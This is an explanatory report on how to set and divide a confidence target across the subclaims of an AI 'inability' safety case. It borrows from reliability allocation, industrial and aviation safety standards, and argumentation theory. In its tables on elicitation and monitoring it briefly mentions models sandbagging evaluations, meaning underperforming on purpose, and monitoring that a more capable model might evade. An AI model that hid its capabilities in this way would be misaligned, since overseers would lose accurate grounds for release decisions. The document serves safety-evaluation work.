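The Department of Defense gives an example of three components with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 and a system target of 0.70. The planner could meet the target by raising only the first component to 0.915, or by raising the first two to 0.882 each. Bringing all three to the same level would require 0.888 each, but the third is already above that, so the planner raises the first two to 0.882 and leaves the third at 0.90.

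The same calculation for the running example, with a target of 0.95, gives:

| Subclaims to raise | Common level needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.214 | Impossible |
| C, A | 1.045 | Impossible |
| C, A, B | 1.002 | Impossible |
| C, A, B, E | 0.9885 | Meets the target |
| All five | 0.9898 | D is already higher |

Even if A, B and C were certain, the doubts about D and E would keep overall confidence at 94.5%. Albert's method therefore raises A, B, C and E to 98.85% and leaves D at 99.5%.

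### Why the schemes treat the strongest subclaim differently

The table shows the confidence, in per cent, that each scheme requires. The AGREE and feasibility columns use the invented counts and ratings above. The confidences in each of those five columns multiply to between 0.950 and 0.951.

| Subclaim | Start | Equal | ARINC | AGREE | Feasibility | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
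| A (scenarios) | 90.0 | 98.98 | 98.59 | 98.98 | 98.67 | 98.85 |
| B (proxy tasks) | 92.0 | 98.98 | 98.87 | 98.98 | 98.83 | 98.85 |
| C (elicitation) | 88.0 | 98.98 | 98.31 | 98.47 | 98.40 | 98.85 |
| D (scores) | 99.5 | 98.98 | 99.93 | 99.74 | 99.93 | 99.50 |
| E (later changes) | 95.0 | 98.98 | 99.30 | 98.73 | 99.17 | 98.85 |

The ARINC analogue keeps the doubts in their original proportions. The doubt about D starts at 1/24 of the doubt about C and must stay at that ratio, so it has to shrink by the same factor, however small it already is. This makes sense if a single change, such as a better grade of parts, lowers every failure rate by the same factor. No comparable change would shrink all the doubts in a safety case at once. Albert's method compares the effort needed to improve each subclaim, and the doubt about D takes the most effort to reduce further.

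In one of the effort functions in Dobó and Szajcz, the effort needed for a small improvement is inversely proportional to the remaining unreliability, so the total effort depends only on the ratio between the old doubt and the new one. Halving a doubt from 0.10 to 0.05 therefore takes the same effort as halving it from 0.010 to 0.005. In the running example, the ARINC analogue takes 14.1 halvings, equal shares take 12.1 (with D left unchanged), and Albert's method takes 11.4. A fifth of the ARINC analogue's effort goes to D, which frees only 0.0043 of extra doubt for the other four subclaims to share.

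The schemes also differ in how they respond to a bad guess about the starting confidences. If an assessor doubles the stated doubt about C to 0.24, the ARINC analogue lowers C's target from 98.3% to 97.5% and raises every other subclaim's target. Albert's common level depends only on the overall target and the subclaims that the planner leaves alone, so it stays at 98.85% whatever the starting confidences of A, B, C and E, provided they are below that level. If D's starting confidence were only 98%, the planner would have to raise all five subclaims, and the common level would move to 98.98%. When the starting values are guesses, this stability is a good reason to prefer Albert's method as a first plan.

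Its weak point is that it assumes every component takes the same effort to improve. The Department of Defense cautions that the result depends on assumptions a real project may not meet, and A to E clearly don't meet this one. Rechecking the scoring of a test takes little work, while finding out what real attackers would try may take months. Other methods allow for these differences. *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment* gives an explicit solution for the case where each stage's unreliability falls exponentially with spending.

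### Where the analogy with components fails

Engineers can measure a component's failure rate, for example by running 100 pumps for 1,000 hours and counting the breakdowns. B, the subclaim that failing the proxy tasks implies being unable to do the real ones, is either true or false of the model in question, so it has no frequency to measure. The 0.92 assigned to it is an assessor's judgement, and another assessor could give 0.80 without making a measurement error.

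Reliability engineers also use judgement, as the feasibility ratings show. But the Department of Defense, which uses predictions to guide design, relies on representative tests to decide whether a system has met its requirement. A developer who assigns 98.85% to B has no such test, and no long record of similar claims to check the figure against.

Components also differ from subclaims in what people can do about a weak one. An engineer whose subsystem falls short can use better parts, simplify the design, run the parts below their rated load or add a backup. Some weak subclaims can also be strengthened. If the elicitation was inadequate, the evaluators can do more of it, which can make C true. If users could restore the capability by fine-tuning, the developer can withhold fine-tuning access, which can make E true. But neither step changes whether the model has the capability, and better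 elicitation may reveal that it does. The work on C would then raise the scores above the threshold, and they would no longer support D.

Evidence about a fixed claim can lower confidence as well as raise it. Before running a test, an assessor can list the possible results and the confidence each would justify. If the assessor is consistent, their current confidence equals the average of these values, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise they would already have a reason to change their confidence. The same holds for a whole programme of tests.

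This limits the developer's chance of success. Let p be the probability that further evidence raises the overall confidence from 0.689, the product of the five starting confidences, to at least 0.95. The average later confidence is then at least 0.95p, and it must equal 0.689, so p is at most 0.689/0.95, or about 0.73. However many tests the developer runs, an assessor who believes the starting figures should give the argument more than a one-in-four chance of missing its target. A reliability engineer with the same numbers doesn't face this limit, because a redesign changes the system itself. The developer can avoid it only by changing the model, its release conditions or the argument, which means estimating the confidences again.

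Some reliability work is closer to the developer's problem because it allocates tests without changing the system. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) divides a fixed number of tests among components to support the strongest claim about the whole system, provided that no failures occur in testing. In its example, the system fails if component 5 fails, or if components 1 and 2, components 2 and 3, or components 1, 3 and 4 fail together. The best division of 20,000 tests gives 4,000 each to components 1, 2 and 3, none to component 4 and 8,000 to component 5.

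Every combination of components that could bring the system down then has 8,000 tests. An earlier strategy, which tests only the components on one shortest working path and divides the tests equally among them, leaves the least-tested combination with 6,667. Component 4 needs no tests because components 1 and 3 already account for 8,000. In a series system, each component can bring the system down alone, so the same reasoning would spread the tests equally. The condition that no test fails is demanding. For the developer's argument, it would be like assuming in advance that every investigation of A to E will come out favourably.

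The engineers' practice of revising allocations also suits inability arguments. The Department of Defense treats allocated reliabilities as guidelines for judging whether a design is feasible. If a subsystem can't reach its figure with current technology, the engineers change the design and allocate again. If no allocation works, they may have to negotiate with the customer. Similarly, a developer who can't reach 98.85% confidence in C could first check whether A, B and E can meet higher targets, which would allow a lower one for C. If they can't, the developer could restrict the release so that the top claim covers fewer uses, add safeguards and include them in the argument, or ask the decision-maker whether a lower overall target would be acceptable.

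## How do safety standards set an integrity target and divide it?

The confidence an argument needs depends on how much risk a decision-maker will tolerate and how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong. So far the running example has assumed a target of 0.95. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plants also start from a tolerable risk, but they turn it into failure rates and working methods for engineers. They rarely mention an assessor's degree of belief.

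### Deriving the target from tolerable risk

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that they take from a 2018 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency on software in nuclear power plants. P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk the system poses if it is, and R_notok is the risk if it isn't. The overall risk is then

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_notok

Collecting the terms in P gives R = R_notok − P × (R_notok − R_ok). If R must not exceed a limit T, then

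P ≥ (R_notok − T) / (R_notok − R_ok)

Suppose the model would contribute to a serious attack within a year with probability 0.01 if the argument is wrong and 0.0001 (R_ok) if it is right. With a limit of 0.001, the required confidence is 0.009/0.0099, or 90.9%. With a limit of 0.0002, it is 0.0098/0.0099, or 99.0%. Making the limit five times stricter reduces the permitted doubt ninefold, from 0.091 to 0.010, because R_ok alone uses up half of the stricter limit. A limit below R_ok would require a confidence above 1, so no argument could justify the release, and the developer would have to make the system itself safer.

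By this formula, with the same two risks, the example's target confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a limit of about 0.0006 a year. The starting confidence of 0.689 corresponds to a risk of about 0.0032 a year, about five times as high.

R_notok is the hard input to estimate, because it depends on how often the model is capable when an inability argument fails, and how often such a model would lead to serious harm. If one failed argument in five involves a capable model, and one such model in twenty causes the harm within a year, R_notok is 0.01. Another assessor could easily arrive at 0.001 or 0.1. The table gives the confidence each value would require, with R_ok kept at 0.0001.

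| Risk if the argument is wrong | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 88.9% |
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 99.90% |
| 1 | 99.91% | 99.99% |

Each tenfold increase in R_notok cuts the permitted doubt to about a tenth. Disagreement about R_notok can therefore matter more than how the doubt is divided among the subclaims. Lee and colleagues point out that people discussing AI safety usually infer the severity of a harm before anyone has observed it, which makes acceptable risk thresholds hard to define. A developer can at least state the R_notok it used to set its target, so that reviewers can dispute it.

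### Integrity levels and their failure bands

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, covers devices such as a controller that closes a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the failure band for each.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk-reduction factor | Failures per hour |
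|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The demand figures apply to functions that act only when something goes wrong, and the hourly figures apply to functions that work continuously or very often. The risk-reduction factor is 1 divided by the probability of failure on demand.

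The International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia explains how an early version of the standard derived the required level from an analysis of the hazard. Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate a rupture once in 50,000 years. The controller may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002, so the owner specifies SIL 3.

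The bands also have a lower limit. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), no one can claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a system in continuous or frequent use, however good the design.

A similar limit for inability arguments would cap the confidence that judgement alone can justify. If reviewers never accepted more than 0.99 for a subclaim that rests on judgement, the confidences in five such subclaims would multiply to at most 0.951, just enough for the example's target. The same argument could reach only 0.895 if it were written out as eleven elements, with a sideclaim for each piece of evidence. Reviewers would then have to lower the target or accept more than 0.99 for the narrower claims.

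### Sharing the risk reduction among layers

Plant designers usually divide the required risk reduction among several protective layers, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. An accident happens only if every layer fails, so the failure probabilities multiply.

The engineering company ABB gives the example of a fire after a distillation column ruptures because its steam control has failed. The calculation multiplies four factors of 0.1 by a factor for a pressure-relief valve, which must be 0.01 to give the stated result of 10⁻⁶. Adding a safety function that fails on one demand in a hundred, which is a modest requirement, lowers the combined figure to 10⁻⁸.

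An inability argument fails if any of its subclaims is false, whereas layered protection fails only if every layer fails. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If four independent subclaims are each false with probability 0.1, there is a 34% chance that at least one is false. Each subclaim therefore needs a higher confidence level than the argument as a whole, while each layer can be less reliable than the whole system.

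A developer can still use layers of protection outside the inability argument. If monitoring would stop nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when the argument is wrong, R_notok falls from 0.01 to 0.001. With the limit of 0.0002, the required confidence drops from 99.0% to 88.9%. The safety case would no longer rest on inability alone, and the developer would need evidence that the monitoring works against a model more capable than expected.

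Layers reduce risk much less if one cause can disable several of them. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a shared cause, such as a power cut, accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. HSE therefore recommends diverse technology, separate utilities and maintenance, and physical distance between systems. It also recommends risk reduction outside the control system, such as a bund, a wall that contains spills.

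ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a formal rule for dividing a safety requirement. It grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Designers may split a level D requirement between two redundant elements, each able to satisfy it alone. They can develop one element to level C and the other to level A, both to level B, or one to level D and the other under ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and ordinary quality management counts as 0, each permitted pair adds up to 4.

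The split is allowed only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Designers have to show that no common cause would make both fail and that a failure in one would not spread to the other. If they can't, both elements keep level D. The split doesn't change the original requirement's limit on random hardware failures.

A developer cannot use this rule to relax subclaims A to E. Elicitation (C) and representative proxy tasks (B) serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. The rule could apply within one subclaim, for instance if two teams each tried to elicit the model's full capability. To meet the independence condition, the teams would have to use different prompts, tools and assumptions about how the model works.

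### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's best-known apportionment closely resembles the equal split of a doubt budget. The US Federal Aviation Administration recounts the history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the Concorde put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated that roughly 10% of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so they set the target for all systems together at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

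The regulators then found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, meaning system failures that would normally destroy it, and divided the target equally:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains in its account of the European guidance that without a fixed allowance for each failure condition, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target until someone had analysed all its systems together. A fixed allowance lets the designers of one system check it without waiting for the rest. Sassofia also describes the figure of one hundred conditions as an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each at its limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the target.

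As with the sum of doubts, the total holds even if the conditions are not independent. A developer could use the same method by assuming that no inability argument will need more than 20 elements and allowing each a doubt of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The elicitation team would then know its requirement before the argument was finished. That requirement would be stricter than necessary if the finished argument had only five or eleven elements.

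The FAA now defends 10⁻⁹ mainly by service experience rather than by this derivation. It kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them, together with other rules, have proved acceptably safe. It doesn't treat the values as accident-rate goals. An inability argument has no comparable service record for correcting a poor first guess.

Standards allow higher rates for less severe failures. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a failure condition that could seriously or fatally injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

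For FAA approval, designers have to meet the numerical target and also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't count if experience indicates that the failure can occur. If a calculation assumes that failures are independent, designers have to look for things that could break that assumption, such as equipment installed close together, a bird strike, or the same manufacturing error in two components.

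Another rule prevents designers from using a strong part to make up for a weak one. It applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. In the FAA's worked example, the hidden failure has a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ and the second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ during a flight. Their product is 10⁻⁹, but the design doesn't comply, because the probability of the hidden failure may not exceed one in 1,000. A comparable rule for AI would require a minimum confidence in the inability argument, however good the developer's monitoring was.

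### Levels of rigour and degrees of belief

IEC (2022) explains that safety integrity covers both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those in software. Counting breakdowns doesn't reveal a mistake in a specification, because every copy of the product has it from the start.

The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex aircraft systems may be impossible. Developers can instead follow a disciplined process of defining, reviewing and verifying requirements, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Software developers follow DO-178C, an aviation standard with levels from A, the most demanding, to E. The level determines how much work they do and which evidence they keep.

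A safety integrity level (SIL) doesn't specify how confident an assessor should be that a system meets it. A controller might have a SIL 2 certificate while an assessor is only 70% sure that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.01. Barrett and colleagues use the term "indirect assessment" for justifying a claimed probability by showing compliance with a standard that defines it. Confidence in that probability then depends on whether the prescribed methods produce systems of that quality, which itself needs evidence.

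Bloomfield and Rushby insist on sound logic at every level but would accept weaker evidence for lower-risk items, and they think a numerical confidence estimate helps to justify how much weaker. An invented two-grade scheme for the running example might look like this.

| Subclaim | Standard rigour | High rigour |
|---|---|---|
| A (scenarios) | Outside experts review the developer's list | Independent red teams search for missing scenarios until new searches add little |
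| B (proxy tasks) | People of known skill attempt the proxy tasks | The same people also attempt realistic exercises, and evaluators compare the results |
| C (elicitation) | Evaluators use better prompts, tools and fine-tuning | A second team repeats the work separately and looks for signs of sandbagging |
| D (scores) | The developer repeats the tests and checks the logs | An outside evaluator reruns and rescores them |
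| E (later changes) | Evaluators test easier tasks to measure the safety margin | They also repeat the full evaluation at fixed intervals with new tools |

The scheme still needs a rule for assigning grades. The reliability engineers' allocation schemes are mostly based on a part's present condition or how hard it is to improve, while aviation standards assign grades based on what happens if the part fails. The aviation rule would at first give each of the subclaims A to E high rigour, because the argument fails if any of them is false.

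Some false subclaims can do less harm than others, though. Suppose users find a way to restore the capability months after release, so E is false, but the developer notices quickly and withdraws the model. The risk from a false E might then be 0.001 instead of 0.01, and doubt about E would add only about a tenth as much risk as the same doubt about C. The developer could therefore justify standard rigour for E. If A is false because nobody imagined the scenario, monitoring may miss the attack too, so A would keep the higher grade.

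Assigning the grades doesn't show that the argument reaches 0.95. That would require evidence that subclaims examined with high rigour are true about 99 times in 100. Reviewers can more easily check whether the developer did the prescribed work.

### What AI developers and regulators require

In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no standard for frontier AI that defines how much rigour a given level of risk requires, so developers had to decide for themselves when they had enough evidence. Most have since written their own rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models.

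Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Many of the frameworks' thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

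The risk tolerance corresponds to T in the formula for required confidence. A company that hasn't set T can't derive a confidence target from it, so it would be surprising if any of these frameworks set a numerical target for inability findings. But the study didn't separately score whether companies set such a target, and some may have revised their frameworks since.

Regulators rely heavily on these documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a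 precise one, companies have little reason to commit to a number.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an example of such a rule. It permits releasing a model with "High" capability only once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That month, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work on its Astra models because it had determined that the models "may have" a critical level of cyber capability.

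That decision puts the burden of proof on those who claim inability, since the safeguards apply before anyone has established that the capability exists. But "may have" doesn't specify how likely the capability must be to trigger them. One reviewer might require safeguards at a 1% chance of critical capability and another at 20%, and both could think they were applying the same rule.

OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, and in September 2026 it described how it would make one for training new models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing this plan would put the company far ahead of current practice, though he wasn't sure it would be enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release. At each stage, the company judges whether its combined protections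 are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, and its safety committees may review the decision. Using several layers of protection follows the same reasoning as in a chemical plant, but OpenAI doesn't say how much each layer must reduce the risk.

Verbal thresholds have a poor record in other fields. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, with serious consequences. They also describe misplaced trust in numbers before the Challenger disaster, when engineers worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk. A published target of 0.95 would settle what "sufficient" means, but it would not make the confidences in A to E more reliable.

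Common standards may come before a confidence target. In September 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quoted OpenAI's call for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Such baselines would resemble the integrity levels of IEC 61508 and could specify, for example, what counts as adequate elicitation. To derive a confidence target, the new body would also have to agree on a tolerable risk and an estimate of R_notok.

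## Why does the weakest subclaim matter most and a strong one so little?

Confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed confidence in its weakest subclaim, because the argument requires all of them to be true. Becoming certain of a strong subclaim barely raises the total, because there was little doubt about it to remove.

### The ceiling

By the chain rule, the confidence that all five subclaims are true is

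P(all five) = P(C) × P(A, B, D and E given C)

The second factor is a probability, at most 1, so the result can't exceed P(C). The same is true of the other subclaims, so overall confidence can't exceed confidence in the weakest of the five. This holds however the subclaims depend on each other.

In the example, the weakest subclaim is C (elicitation), at 0.88. Even if the developer proved that the threat scenarios are complete (A), the proxy tasks representative (B), the scores correct (D) and the capability impossible to restore (E), the assessor would be only 88% sure of the conclusion. The argument therefore can't reach the 0.95 target while any subclaim is below 0.95. The next table uses the product rule to show how confidence in the conclusion changes as the developer makes the subclaims certain one at a time, starting from either the weakest or the strongest.

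| Subclaims made certain | Weakest first | Strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| One | 0.783 (C) | 0.692 (D) |
| Two | 0.870 (C, A) | 0.729 (D, E) |
| Three | 0.945 (C, A, B) | 0.792 (D, E, B) |
| Four | 0.995 (C, A, B, E) | 0.880 (D, E, B, A) |

A developer who starts with the strongest subclaims can perfect four of the five and still be seven points short. In the fragment that Barrett and colleagues worked through, the lowest of the seven confidences is 0.6, for detecting every novel attack within one day. Even if the other six elements were certain, confidence in the whole fragment would be 0.6.

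The ceiling also rules out some ways of combining confidences, such as averaging. The example's five confidences average 0.929, which is above the ceiling for an argument that needs all five subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a review by the safety researchers Graydon and Holloway, who tested several published methods on arguments with about 20 subclaims, one of them very doubtful. Most of the methods still gave high confidence in the conclusion. With 19 subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.10, for instance, the average is 0.95 and the product is 0.08. Graydon and Holloway also tested a method on a system whose safety depends on a complete list of hazards. When they cut the confidence in that list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

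Bloomfield and Rushby would catch such a case earlier, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every subclaim as true. They still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, since one weak subclaim sharply lowers the confidence calculated by either method, which prompts a closer look.

An argument can't reach its target confidence unless every subclaim does, but it can still fall far short when they all do. Seven independent subclaims at 95% each give 0.95⁷, or 69.8%. If they might not be independent, the argument is guaranteed only 65%, because the seven 5% doubts could add up to 35%. A reviewer can therefore reject an argument if any subclaim falls below the target, but has to check the combined confidence before accepting it.

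### Arguments as strong as their weakest link

*Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence than its weakest link. In the twentieth century, Nicholas Rescher and John Pollock went further, each proposing rules under which a deductive argument is exactly as strong as its weakest premise.

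Rescher's rule concerns plausibility, a rating from 0 to 1 for how acceptable a statement is. It holds that a conclusion entailed by consistent premises is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, explains why this makes "A and B" exactly as plausible as the less plausible of the two. "A and B" entails A and also entails B, so it can't be more plausible than either. A and B, taken as separate premises, entail "A and B", so it can't be less plausible than the lower of the two.

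The first half of this derivation, the ceiling, also holds for probabilities, but the second half does not. In Walton's counterexample, "the first flip will be heads" and "the second flip will be heads" each have probability 0.5, but both are true with probability only 0.25. He also imagines good evidence that Jones is under five feet tall and good evidence that Jones is a star forward in professional basketball. Each statement may be plausible alone, but together they are hardly believable. Rescher required the premises to be compatible with background facts as well as with each other, but Walton objects that Rescher never specified which facts count.

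In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), Pollock defends the rule that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise. He considers 100 independent premises with a probability of 0.99 each. Their conjunction has a probability of only 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could justifiably use all 100 together. But an engineer will readily calculate the size of a bridge girder from 100 independent measurements. Pollock concludes that the strength of an argument can't follow the probability calculus, and that adding premises weakens a deductive argument only if the new ones are weaker than the rest.

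The example doesn't support that conclusion, because the engineer doesn't need all 100 measurements to be right. If each is within its stated tolerance 99 times in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one is outside it. The girder will probably hold anyway, because engineers build in a margin that one slightly wrong measurement rarely exceeds, whereas an inability argument has no such margin between its subclaims.

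Pollock measures degrees of justification on a scale with no upper limit, so they aren't probabilities and his minimum rule doesn't contradict probability theory. But a decision-maker's target of 0.95 is a probability, and so is the confidence in the formula that derives a target from tolerable risk. A reviewer who applied the minimum rule to five independent subclaims at exactly 0.95 would approve the argument, although the probability that at least one subclaim is false would be 0.23, more than four times the permitted 0.05.

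Walton describes a compromise from early expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The program takes the lowest confidence among the premises and multiplies it by the confidence in the rule that connects them to the conclusion. With premises at 0.90 and 0.60 and a rule at 0.60, this gives 0.36. The result depends on how the writer words the argument. If A to E are all premises, it is 0.88, but if the writer makes A part of the connecting rule, it falls to 0.88 × 0.90, or 0.79.

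Pardo and colleagues compare the weakest-link rule with the last-link rule, under which an argument is as strong as its final step. Suppose someone was born in Scotland, so is probably Scottish (strength 1), and so probably likes whisky (strength 3). The same person loves fitness, so probably doesn't like whisky (strength 2). The fitness argument is stronger under the weakest-link rule, by 2 to 1, and the Scottish argument is stronger under the last-link rule, by 3 to 2. The last-link rule would be dangerous in a safety case because, if E is the last step of the inability argument, the argument would get a strength of 0.95, exactly on target, regardless of the doubt about elicitation.

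### Doubts that add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how doubt, which he called uncertainty, passes from premises to conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first proving, in 1966, that the doubt in a conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts in its premises. Adding an uncertain premise raises that limit even if it is no weaker than the others.

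Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add that this limit can't be improved without further information. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, its uncertainty can be as high as the sum of their uncertainties, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. With twenty such premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, the conclusion's probability could therefore be 0.

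A fair lottery illustrates the worst case. If exactly one of 100 tickets will win, each has a 0.99 probability of losing. The 100 doubts of 0.01 add up to 1, and the conjunction, that every ticket will lose, is certainly false. Under the minimum rule alone, the conjunction would get a confidence of 0.99, the same as each premise.

Pollock avoids this result by arguing that the premises defeat each other, because everyone knows that one ticket must win. His solution does not apply if each ticket wins independently with probability 0.01, because there may be no winner, so nothing contradicts the 100 premises. The minimum rule then gives the argument that every ticket will lose a strength of 0.99, the same as a single premise, but the probability that they all lose is only 0.37.

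Adams and Levine also explain why people can rely on long arguments in everyday life. In their example, 629 of the 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are, since that depends on every answer, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are. For that to be false, at least 30 of the 629 answers would have to be wrong.

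The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula for such cases. It multiplies each premise's probability of being false by 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of premises, including that one, that would all have to fail to break the argument. If each answer in the survey is wrong with probability 0.01, the weighted probabilities add up to 629 × 0.01/30, or 0.21. The conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable, however the errors are related. Without the weights, the sum would be 6.29, too large to guarantee any minimum probability for the conclusion.

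The inability argument fails if any one subclaim is false, so k is 1 and every doubt counts in full. A developer can't get the survey's protection by adding more subclaims of the same kind. Johnson and Blair (1992), in *Introduction*, recall a talk in which Rescher compared some arguments to a chain, which a single flaw undercuts. Subclaims A to E form such a chain.

### When the minimum is right

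Overall confidence equals confidence in the weakest subclaim when the doubts are nested, meaning that whenever any subclaim is false, the weakest is false too. This happens whenever one subclaim implies another. Suppose the developer claims that the threat scenarios cover every attack a lone non-expert could attempt (0.95) and that they cover every attack anyone could attempt (0.90). The second subclaim implies the first, so both are true with probability 0.90. Multiplying the two confidence levels would give 0.855 and count the same doubt twice. The developer should delete the first subclaim, because it adds nothing.

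Subclaims A to E would be nested only if adequate elicitation guaranteed complete scenarios, representative tasks, correct scores and no later recovery of the capability, which it clearly doesn't. An assessor who reports 0.88 as the confidence in the argument assumes the most favourable dependence possible between the subclaims.

The minimum is still useful for deciding what to challenge. Walton notes that someone resisting an argument will look for its weakest premise, since rejecting one premise is enough to avoid the conclusion. For the same reason, a reviewer looking for grounds to refuse a release should normally start with C.

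### What a stronger subclaim adds

Under the product rule, raising a subclaim's confidence c by some amount raises the overall confidence P by P/c times that amount, where P/c is the product of the other four confidences. Reliability engineers call this quantity a component's Birnbaum importance. In a series system, it is the probability that all the other components work, in which case whether the system works depends on this one.

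The table shows how many percentage points of overall confidence the developer gains by improving one subclaim and leaving the others at their starting values.

| Subclaim | Starting doubt | Gain per extra point | Gain from halving the doubt | Gain from removing the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scenarios) | 0.100 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| B (proxy tasks) | 0.080 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| C (elicitation) | 0.120 | 0.78 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
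| D (scores) | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| E (later changes) | 0.050 | 0.72 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

One more point of confidence in a subclaim adds almost the same amount to the overall confidence for every subclaim, 0.0078 for C and 0.0069 for D. But C has twelve points of doubt and D has half a point, so halving the doubt about C adds 27 times as much as halving the doubt about D. Whether the developer should work on C first also depends on how much effort each halving takes.

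When the doubts are summed, each extra point of confidence in any subclaim raises the guaranteed minimum by one point, so halving the doubt about C adds 6 points and halving the doubt about D adds 0.25. If the minimum rule were correct, halving the doubt about C would add only 2 points, because A would become the weakest at 0.90, and halving any other doubt would add nothing.

These differences depend on how often each subclaim is the only false one. If the subclaims are independent, C is false in 120 of 1,000 equally likely situations, and it is the only false subclaim in 94 of them. Better elicitation that made C true in all 120 would repair the argument in those 94, but another subclaim would still be false in the other 26. D is the only false subclaim in 3 or 4 situations. Even if the doubts don't overlap, D is false in just 5 situations, so certainty about D can add at most half a percentage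 point of the 26 the developer needs to get from 0.689 to 0.95.

The developer gains little by raising confidence in D further but still has to keep it high, because a drop would substantially lower the overall confidence. For example, if a reviewer finds that the score threshold rests on noisy human baselines and lowers confidence in D to 0.80, the overall confidence drops from 0.689 to 0.554.

Improving a subclaim also raises overall confidence more when the other subclaims are strong. Raising C from 0.88 to 0.985 adds 8.2 points if the others stay at their starting values. The same improvement adds 10.1 points if the developer has already raised the others to their levels in the unequal split of the doubt budget. The first improvements to a weak argument can therefore look disappointing even when the developer has chosen the right subclaim.

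## Where is the next piece of evidence worth most?

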